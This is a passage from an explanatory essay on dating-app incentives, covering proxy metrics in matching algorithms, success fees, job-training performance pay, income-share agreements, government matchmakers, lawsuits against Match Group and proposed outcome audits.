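At first, the algorithm stops introducing people who would never have replied, so both kinds of conversation become more common. After that, the simplest way to get more long conversations is to show everyone the app's wittiest chatters, who crowd out some of the people who want to meet. Long conversations have doubled by the last row, but there are fewer relationships than at the start.

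The app's original research would have been correct, since 10% of long conversations did lead to a relationship. By the last row only 4% do, and the app will keep counting long conversations as successes unless it rechecks how often they lead to relationships.

### Safeguards

The most direct check is to ask a random sample of users, six months after each introduction, whether they are in a relationship with that person. If the app followed up 500 long conversations from before the change and 500 from after, a fall from 10% to 4% in the share where the pair were in a relationship would be easy to detect. Engineers should keep the answers out of the training data, because an algorithm that learns from them could start to favour people who give cheerful answers.

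The app should also count relationships per introduction, not just per long conversation. In the second row of the table, the share of long conversations that lead to a relationship falls from 10% to about 9%, even though the app produces more couples.

Tracking several measures makes it harder for an algorithm to succeed by exploiting one. In this example, exchanges of phone numbers would probably fall as banter increased. But if engineers combine the measures into a single score, the algorithm will raise that score in whatever way is easiest. It may be safer to train on one measure and reject any change that makes another much worse. Engineers have to choose the second measure carefully, though. Spotify's new system led to much more lasting listening but reduced the number of shows people tried, so a rule against any drop in that number would have blocked it.

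A platform can also limit how far each new algorithm departs from the last. Bastani and colleagues describe methods that penalise large departures, and others that maximise a cautious estimate of the benefit rather than the most likely one. Both make an algorithm less likely to act on errors in its predictions, but they also slow improvement.

Finally, a platform could keep a small random group of users on an older algorithm for several years. It could also show a few random recommendations, since off-policy evaluation can't estimate the outcomes of pairings that the old algorithm never recommended.

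These long experiments are harder to run on a dating app than on Spotify, because people using different algorithms can meet and compete for the same partners. The Swiss trial gave each group its own places so that the groups wouldn't compete for them. A dating app could assign whole cities to one algorithm or the other, but it would need many more cities than the two areas in CoupLink's trial.

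## Success fees, public matchmakers and legal duties

A dating company would have more reason to produce lasting couples if customers paid for something other than time on the app. Governments can also run matching services or make companies legally responsible for how they treat users.

### Charging for a relationship

A success fee is a payment due only when a defined good outcome occurs. Suppose two subscribers each pay $20 a month, and each would stay for ten more months if they never met. Introducing them costs the company $400 in future subscriptions, so a success fee of more than $400 per couple would make the introduction worthwhile.

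A success fee is hard to collect because the couple know they are together and the company doesn't. If only half of all couples report their relationship, the fee has to exceed $800, and at that price even fewer will report it.

Japan's marriage agencies have charged success fees for years. Clients usually pay a joining fee, a monthly fee and, when they leave to marry, a success fee, often around 200,000 yen (roughly $1,300). If the monthly fee is 15,000 yen, the success fee equals about 13 months of payments, which gives the agency a reason to get clients engaged quickly.

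Agencies have had to write rules about what counts as a success. Most define it as an engagement, but some include couples who have only been dating for a few months, which makes advertised success rates hard to compare. Some contracts also count it as a success, and charge the fee, if a couple spend a night together or keep seeing each other past a time limit. Some set a penalty for concealing an engagement.

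These rules show that a company can collect success fees if it supervises its clients closely, which would be hard for an app with millions of users. Engagement rates are weak evidence of the fee's effect, because people who hand over proof of their income and pay an agency every month are unusually determined to marry. The rates also don't measure how the marriages turn out.

An engagement fee can also reward bad advice. A counsellor whose client has doubts about a fiancé earns the fee by talking her out of them. Postponing the payment would help, but it would make the fee worth much less to the company. If a couple owe $1,000 on their fifth anniversary, and 60% of couples are still together and willing to pay, the company can expect $600. At an interest rate of 10%, that is worth about $370 on the wedding day. The company would also collect from unhappy couples who had stayed together.

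Traditional matchmakers avoid having to collect a fee after a match by charging thousands of dollars before the first introduction. These contracts typically promise a set number of introductions, so a client who pays $10,000 for ten pays the same whether the second leads to a marriage or none do. In theory, a large enough upfront price removes the matchmaker's reason to delay a match, but the matchmaker then gains from a good match only through its reputation and can save money by choosing introductions carelessly.

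Users could also set the price themselves. In 2023 a lawyer in Los Angeles offered $5,000 on TikTok to whoever introduced her to her future husband. An app could let all users name such a bounty when they join and have a third party hold the money. The app would collect it once both partners confirm that they have met, want to meet again and are pausing their profiles. Users could revise the sum when they leave, since by then they would know more about what the match was worth.

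Many users would probably revise their bounty to zero. Bounties would also give the company a reason to favour the users who offered most. If a popular man would suit two women equally well, and one has offered $5,000 and the other $50, the app earns more by showing him to the first. Confirming a few dates is easy only because they happen so early, so the app would again be maximising a proxy, although a better one than messages.

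Match.com tried something like the reverse of a success fee by promising some subscribers six free months if they didn't "meet someone special". In its complaint, quoted in *Owner of Match.com, OkCupid, Other Dating Sites Will Pay $14M* (2025), the US government said that people bought nearly 2.5 million subscriptions with this guarantee and that Match granted 32,438 free renewals, or about 1.3%. It is very unlikely that the buyers of the other 98.7% had all met someone.

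The conditions probably explain most of the gap. Subscribers had to keep up a public profile with an approved photo, message five different people every month, and claim the free months during the last week of their subscription. PPC Land also reports that subscribers could misread a question meant to establish whether they had met someone. Even an honest version of the offer would have given Match little reason to find people partners, because six more months of access cost it almost nothing and kept another profile on the site.

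| Contract | What counts as success | Who verifies it | How users could cheat | How the company could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success fee | An engagement or wedding | The couple, or a civil register | Hide the relationship | Press doubtful clients to settle, or refuse hard cases |
| Large upfront fee | Usually a number of introductions | The client | Little opportunity | Make careless introductions |
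| User-set bounty | Whatever both partners confirm | Both partners | Cut the sum to zero | Favour the highest bidders |
| Guarantee | Failure to meet anyone | The company | Claim to be single | Bury the conditions |

Success fees work more smoothly in recruitment, because an employer can't easily hide a new worker who comes to the office every day. An outside recruiter often charges the employer 20% or more of the worker's first-year pay, and refunds some of it if the worker leaves within about three months. After that, the recruiter has no financial interest in the match.

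### Paying job training centres by results

Job training provides the best evidence on paying for outcomes, because governments have used such payments on a large scale and researchers could check the results against a randomised trial.

Under the US Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, several hundred local agencies trained poor and unemployed people. States gave bonuses to agencies that met performance standards based mainly on how many trainees had jobs, and at what wage, when they left the programme or about three months later.

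Critics worried about cream-skimming, or scoring well on an outcome measure by choosing clients who would have done well anyway. The table illustrates this incentive with invented numbers for two groups of 100 applicants.

| Applicants | In work without training | In work with training | Jobs due to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently laid-off office workers | 80 | 82 | 2 |
| People out of work for years | 20 | 40 | 20 |

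An agency with 100 places would score 82 if it trained the office workers and only 40 if it trained the others, even though training the others would do ten times as much good.

In *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith tested how the system worked in practice. They used a national trial in which about 20,000 applicants in 16 areas were randomly offered or denied training, which let them compare the short-run measures that earned the bonuses with the training's real effects on later employment and earnings.

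Agencies responded to the standards, but the short-run measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the long-run effects. Someone who earns a good wage on leaving the programme may have been employable all along. A long course may also make a participant score poorly at first, even if they gain from it later.

Cream-skimming, by contrast, did little damage because the training, unlike in the table above, apparently helped people who were hard to place about as much as people who were easy to place. Some staff also resisted the incentive. In an earlier study of a centre in Texas, Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber found that case workers tended to favour the applicants who were worst off.

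Agencies also had some freedom over when to record a trainee as having left, and therefore over when the government measured whether the trainee had a job. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004) found that agencies timed these reports to win larger bonuses, and that this made the training less effective. A company running a dating app would have the same incentive if it could choose when to ask couples how they were getting on.

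Even when companies are paid for longer-lasting results, they can neglect people who are harder to help. From 2011, Britain's Work Programme paid private companies mainly after a participant had been in work for three or six months, with further payments for up to two years. The most a company could earn per participant ranged from under £4,000 for some groups to nearly £14,000 for those the government expected to be hardest to help. James Rees, Adam Whitworth and Elle Carter (2014) found that companies still concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected others. The groups were so broad that the cost of placing people varied within each one, and companies could tell who would be cheap to place.

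A contract could instead pay for the difference a service makes. Suppose a public agency randomly assigns 10,000 people to a job platform and another 2,000 to a comparison group that doesn't use it. If 44% of the platform's users and 40% of the comparison group find permanent work, the platform has helped about 400 more people find jobs. At $1,000 per person, the platform earns $400,000. It gains nothing by seeking out people who would have found work anyway, because the comparison group contains about the same share of them.

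However, chance would greatly affect the bill. With groups of this size, the measured difference could easily be 2.4 points too high or too low, changing the payment by about $240,000. The contract would also reward the platform for displacing the people it had held back from the service, unless the agency assigned each town entirely to one group.

### Income-share agreements

In an income-share agreement, a student pays a school a share of her later earnings instead of tuition. In principle, this is a success fee tied to an outcome that matters more than a first job and is easy to verify with payslips and tax returns.

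BloomTech, a coding school formerly called Lambda School, was the best-known American example. Most of its agreements required graduates who earned at least $50,000 in a related job to pay 17% of their income until they had made 24 monthly payments or paid $30,000. A graduate earning $60,000 would pay $20,400 in total, while one earning $49,000 would pay nothing. This gives the school a strong reason to get graduates just above $50,000, and graduates some reason to stay just below it.

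In April 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took action against BloomTech and its chief executive, Austen Allred. The bureau found that the school had told students its income share agreements weren't loans, although they carried an average finance charge of about $4,000. The school had advertised job placement rates of 71% to 86%, when its own figures were closer to 50% and sometimes as low as 30%. Allred had also announced a 100% placement rate for a group that contained only one student.

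The most important finding for the theory of success fees was that BloomTech had sold many of the agreements to investors, though it told students that it got paid only if they did well. Once the school had the investors' money, a graduate's failure cost the investors instead. The bureau permanently banned BloomTech from consumer lending and banned Allred from student lending for ten years.

This was largely a case of deception, so it doesn't prove that an honest income-share agreement would fail. But students who expect to earn a lot would rather pay a fixed sum, which leaves the school with those who expect to earn less. Daniel Herbst and Nathaniel Hendren (2024) used surveys of students' expectations to estimate that, to make up for this, a typical student would have to repay $1.64 for every dollar of funding, more than most would accept.

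Even BloomTech's contract gave nobody a stake in a graduate's earnings after 24 payments. A ten-year contract would need a buyer or lender willing to wait that long, and the school would have to keep a large share of it.

### Governments as matchmakers

A city government can run a dating app without needing its residents to keep dating. Tokyo launched one in September 2024 and set the price at 11,000 yen (about $70) for two years of use, so it earns no more from someone who searches for 18 months than from someone who finds a partner in the first week. Users must prove that they are single, document their income, attend an interview and declare that they want to marry.

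By 2026 the app had led to at least 285 marriages, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates Oct '26* (2026). Tokyo has more than 70,000 weddings a year, so this is roughly one wedding in 500 in the less than two years since the launch. We can't calculate a success rate without the number of users, and some of these people would have married someone anyway. Still, the number of marriages is a more relevant result than commercial apps usually publish.

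Singapore began a pilot called FirstDate in 2026 for government workers aged 21 to 35. It shows each person one match at a time and, like Hinge's Most Compatible, uses the Gale-Shapley algorithm. SEXTECHGUIDE reports that users sign in with the national digital identity system and join in cycles, and that sign-ups for the next cycle open on October 20. The pilot is too new to have results.

In Saitama, next to Tokyo, a public matchmaking service counted 38 marriages in the 2019 financial year, including 21 between people its AI had paired. Japan's national government then set aside 2 billion yen to help other regions adopt such systems. In 2024 Saha, a district of the South Korean city of Busan, offered 20 million won (about $14,000) to couples who met at its events and married. Such a payment gives couples a reason to report their marriage, but it might also tempt two friends to marry for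 the money.

Governments that act as matchmakers mostly want more births. That goal overlaps with what many users want, but it changes who gets help and what officials count as success. FirstDate's upper age limit makes sense for raising the birth rate, but not for helping a lonely 45-year-old. A measure based on births would also count a couple who have two children and then divorce as a success, and a couple who marry at 38 and live happily without children as a failure.

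In 1984 Singapore set up the Social Development Unit to introduce graduates to each other, because its leaders worried that educated women were having too few children. A matchmaker with no motive to keep people using its service can still have aims that its users would reject.

A public matchmaker may also have little reason to be good. A city can keep a neglected app running for years, even though a company with a terrible app would eventually lose its customers. Officials who want to announce many marriages have some of the same incentives as an agency paid for engagements.

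Public services have a great advantage in their access to official records. A government that already knows its users' legal identities could, with their permission, check marriage and divorce registers ten years later. If a cycle attracted too many applicants, the government could also choose among them by lottery and compare those admitted with those turned away. Civil servants might reasonably hesitate to let their employer track their relationships for a decade, so someone other than the employer should hold the data.

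### What lawsuits have tested

Six users sued Match Group in a California federal court on February 14, 2024, in *Oksayan v. Match Group*. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Clarkson Law Firm, 2024) made eleven claims, including false advertising, negligent design and failure to warn. The users alleged that Tinder, Hinge and The League use unpredictable rewards, notifications and limits on likes to create compulsive users, then sell those users subscriptions that remove the limits. They argued that this contradicts promises such as Hinge's "Designed to be Deleted".

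They described the same conflict that appears in the economic models, but sought remedies for addiction and financial harm. They asked for warnings, an end to certain unlimited subscriptions, help for users to make healthier choices, and refunds. A company could have done all of this without changing which people it recommends.

*Match Group addictive design lawsuit should be arbitrated, US judge says* (Whitford, 2024) reports that a magistrate judge sent the dispute to arbitration on December 5, 2024, because users had agreed to arbitrate in the apps' terms of service. Top Class Actions' *Oksayan, et al. v. MatchGroup Inc* (2024) adds that the judge put the court case on hold, and that Match Group called the claims "preposterous". The court never decided whether the allegations were true, and no later ruling seems to have revived the case.

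Users must now bring their claims one by one, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (2024). Burak Oksayan, for whom the case is named, listed two purchases totaling $44.98, and few people will pay a lawyer over such a sum. The ruling also removed the most obvious way outsiders might have seen Match Group's internal tests, since a lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents, while arbitration is usually private.

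The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, had more success. *Federal Trade Commission's Complaint*, filed in 2019, alleged that Match.com had advertised messages from people it had flagged as possible fraudsters and had exposed new subscribers to messages from such people. It also made allegations about the company's six-month guarantee, its suspension of users who disputed a bill, and its confusing cancellation process.

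In August 2025 Match agreed to pay $14 million to settle an FTC deception suit. The settlement requires it to be honest about guarantees, stop locking out people who dispute charges and make cancellation simpler. Match admitted no liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025).

The allegation about fraudsters came closest to the quality of matches, because a fake admirer is worse than none, but the settlement terms deal with billing and guarantees. A larger settlement, in a case purely about price, would pay $60.5 million to older Tinder users in California who paid more than younger ones. Bloomberg Law's *Tinder $60.5 Million Age Bias Class Action Deal Gets Early Nod* (2026) reports that a judge gave it preliminary approval in January.

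### What new rules would require

Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, published proposals for dating apps in February 2026, most of them about money. Apps would give 30 days' notice of price rises, let people cancel with one click, offer full refunds during the first 14 days, and refund the unused part of a subscription after that.

These rules would be fairer to users, but the last one, automatic refunds, could slightly weaken a company's incentive to match them. Suppose someone pays $60 for six months and finds a partner after one. At present the company keeps the $60 and has one fewer person to serve. With refunds it would keep $10, so it would lose $50 by making the match quickly.

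Other proposals would directly regulate whom the app shows to whom. Apps would have to explain in plain language what makes a profile more or less visible, and how paying changes the quality and number of matches. They couldn't secretly reduce someone's visibility unless that person had broken the rules. They also couldn't put highly compatible people behind a paywall, as Groundwork says Hinge does with Standouts.

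The paywall ban is the boldest idea, but it would be hard to enforce. Hinge could comply by abolishing Standouts and moving the same people to the bottom of the ordinary list. Unlike a paywall, this would be invisible to users, who can't see that someone is 400th in the list. The proposals also include no check on whether users end up in relationships.

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it, and the rules would apply 12 months after the Act came into force. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some large cross-border infringements.

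The Act overlaps with Groundwork's list on billing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that companies would need a user's active agreement to turn a free trial into a paid plan, and would have to send reminders before renewals and let people cancel online in a few clicks.

The Act would also regulate addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that this proposal and another recent one on children's online safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. Companies would have to let users switch off features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily use.

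The Commission considered having such features off by default. It decided against this partly because it would disrupt companies' business models, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, with people clicking through confusing settings until they give up. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported action on addictive design preferred that users opt in.

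Endless swiping might well count as a feature that encourages compulsive use. But a user who switched it off would presumably still see the same algorithm's suggestions in the same order, so someone who swipes late into the night might sleep more without getting a better match.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, explain that under one clause, continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision even if the user buys nothing. A regulator might then argue that an app had distorted that decision by misleading users about their chances in order to keep them searching. Nobody has tested this argument, and it would require evidence of what the app was doing.

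| | Billing | Addictive or manipulative design | Whom the app recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oksayan v. Match Group | Refunds | Warnings, limits on some subscriptions | Nothing |
| FTC settlement with Match | Guarantees, disputes, cancellation | Nothing beyond cancellation | Nothing |
| Groundwork's proposals | Notice, cancellation, refunds | Mostly through the ban on artificial scarcity | Disclosure, no secret penalties, no paywall for the best matches |
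| Digital Fairness Act | Trials, renewals, cancellation | Off switch, ban on manipulative interfaces | Nothing directly |

### The case for outcome audits

A law could require large platforms to let an independent auditor check whether their matches are any good, which none of these rules would reveal. The auditor would draw a random sample of everyone who joined in a given month, including people who had since deleted their accounts, and ask them a year later whether they had found what they wanted.

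Publishing the results would also strengthen the commercial reasons to match people well. At the moment, users who don't find a partner can't tell whether the app is bad or they were unlucky. If 30% of relationship-seekers on one app had a partner after a year, compared with 15% on another, the better app could advertise the difference and charge more.

US law already ties money to students' long-run outcomes at colleges. Under a law passed in 2025, a college programme can lose access to federal student loans if its graduates earn too little four years after finishing. For undergraduate programmes, officials compare graduates' earnings with those of working adults who have only a high-school diploma. The earnings come from government records, so colleges can't choose which graduates to report.

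This test measures graduates' earnings rather than how much the programme added to them, so a college can pass by admitting students who would have earned well anyway. Dating audits would have the same problem if they compared whole apps. An app for people who want to marry would score higher than Tinder even with a worse algorithm, and any app could raise its score by turning away people with poor prospects.

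A fairer audit would compare groups within the same app. The company would replace its own algorithm with a simple published ranking rule for a small random share of users, perhaps in a few randomly chosen cities so that the groups didn't compete for partners. If the users with the simple rule were more likely to find a partner, the company would need to explain why its own algorithm did worse.

The biggest companies can afford such an audit. An auditor who randomised individuals would need about 3,800 answers from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of users with a partner. At $30 an answer, that would cost roughly $230,000, while Match Group takes in almost $10 million a day. Randomising cities would cost more, since people in the same city tend to have similar results. A start-up might not be able to afford either kind of audit, so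 the duty should depend on company size.

Privacy is a more serious objection. The FTC alleged that OkCupid gave an outside company access to nearly three million users' photos, along with location data, without telling the users or restricting how the company could use the data. After reading that, few people would want a dating company to keep records on their marriage. The auditor could hold the contact details and answers, and give the company only totals.

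Privacy rules can also make outcomes harder to measure. Groundwork proposes that apps delete a user's data within about 30 days of the account closing and not keep it indefinitely to train algorithms. Applied strictly, this would erase the record of a couple's introduction soon after they left the app, so a later marriage could not be traced to it. Lawmakers could exempt people who agree to a follow-up survey and let only the auditor keep their records.

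The gaming that Courty and Marschke found would probably return in new forms. If companies knew that the survey came after 12 months, they could send a burst of introductions in the eleventh month. The auditor should vary the survey dates and pick the sample from lists that the company has already handed over. The auditor should also ask whether people are happy with the outcome. Otherwise, an app might profit by encouraging couples to settle for poor matches.

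Companies might also ignore the duty. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits for bias by race and sex. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The law largely lets employers decide whether it covers their software. An audit duty for matching platforms would need a regulator to name the companies it applies to.

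Regulators could start by demanding evidence that already exists, such as Tinder's records of its own tests. The FTC had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information about its data sharing, but it won.
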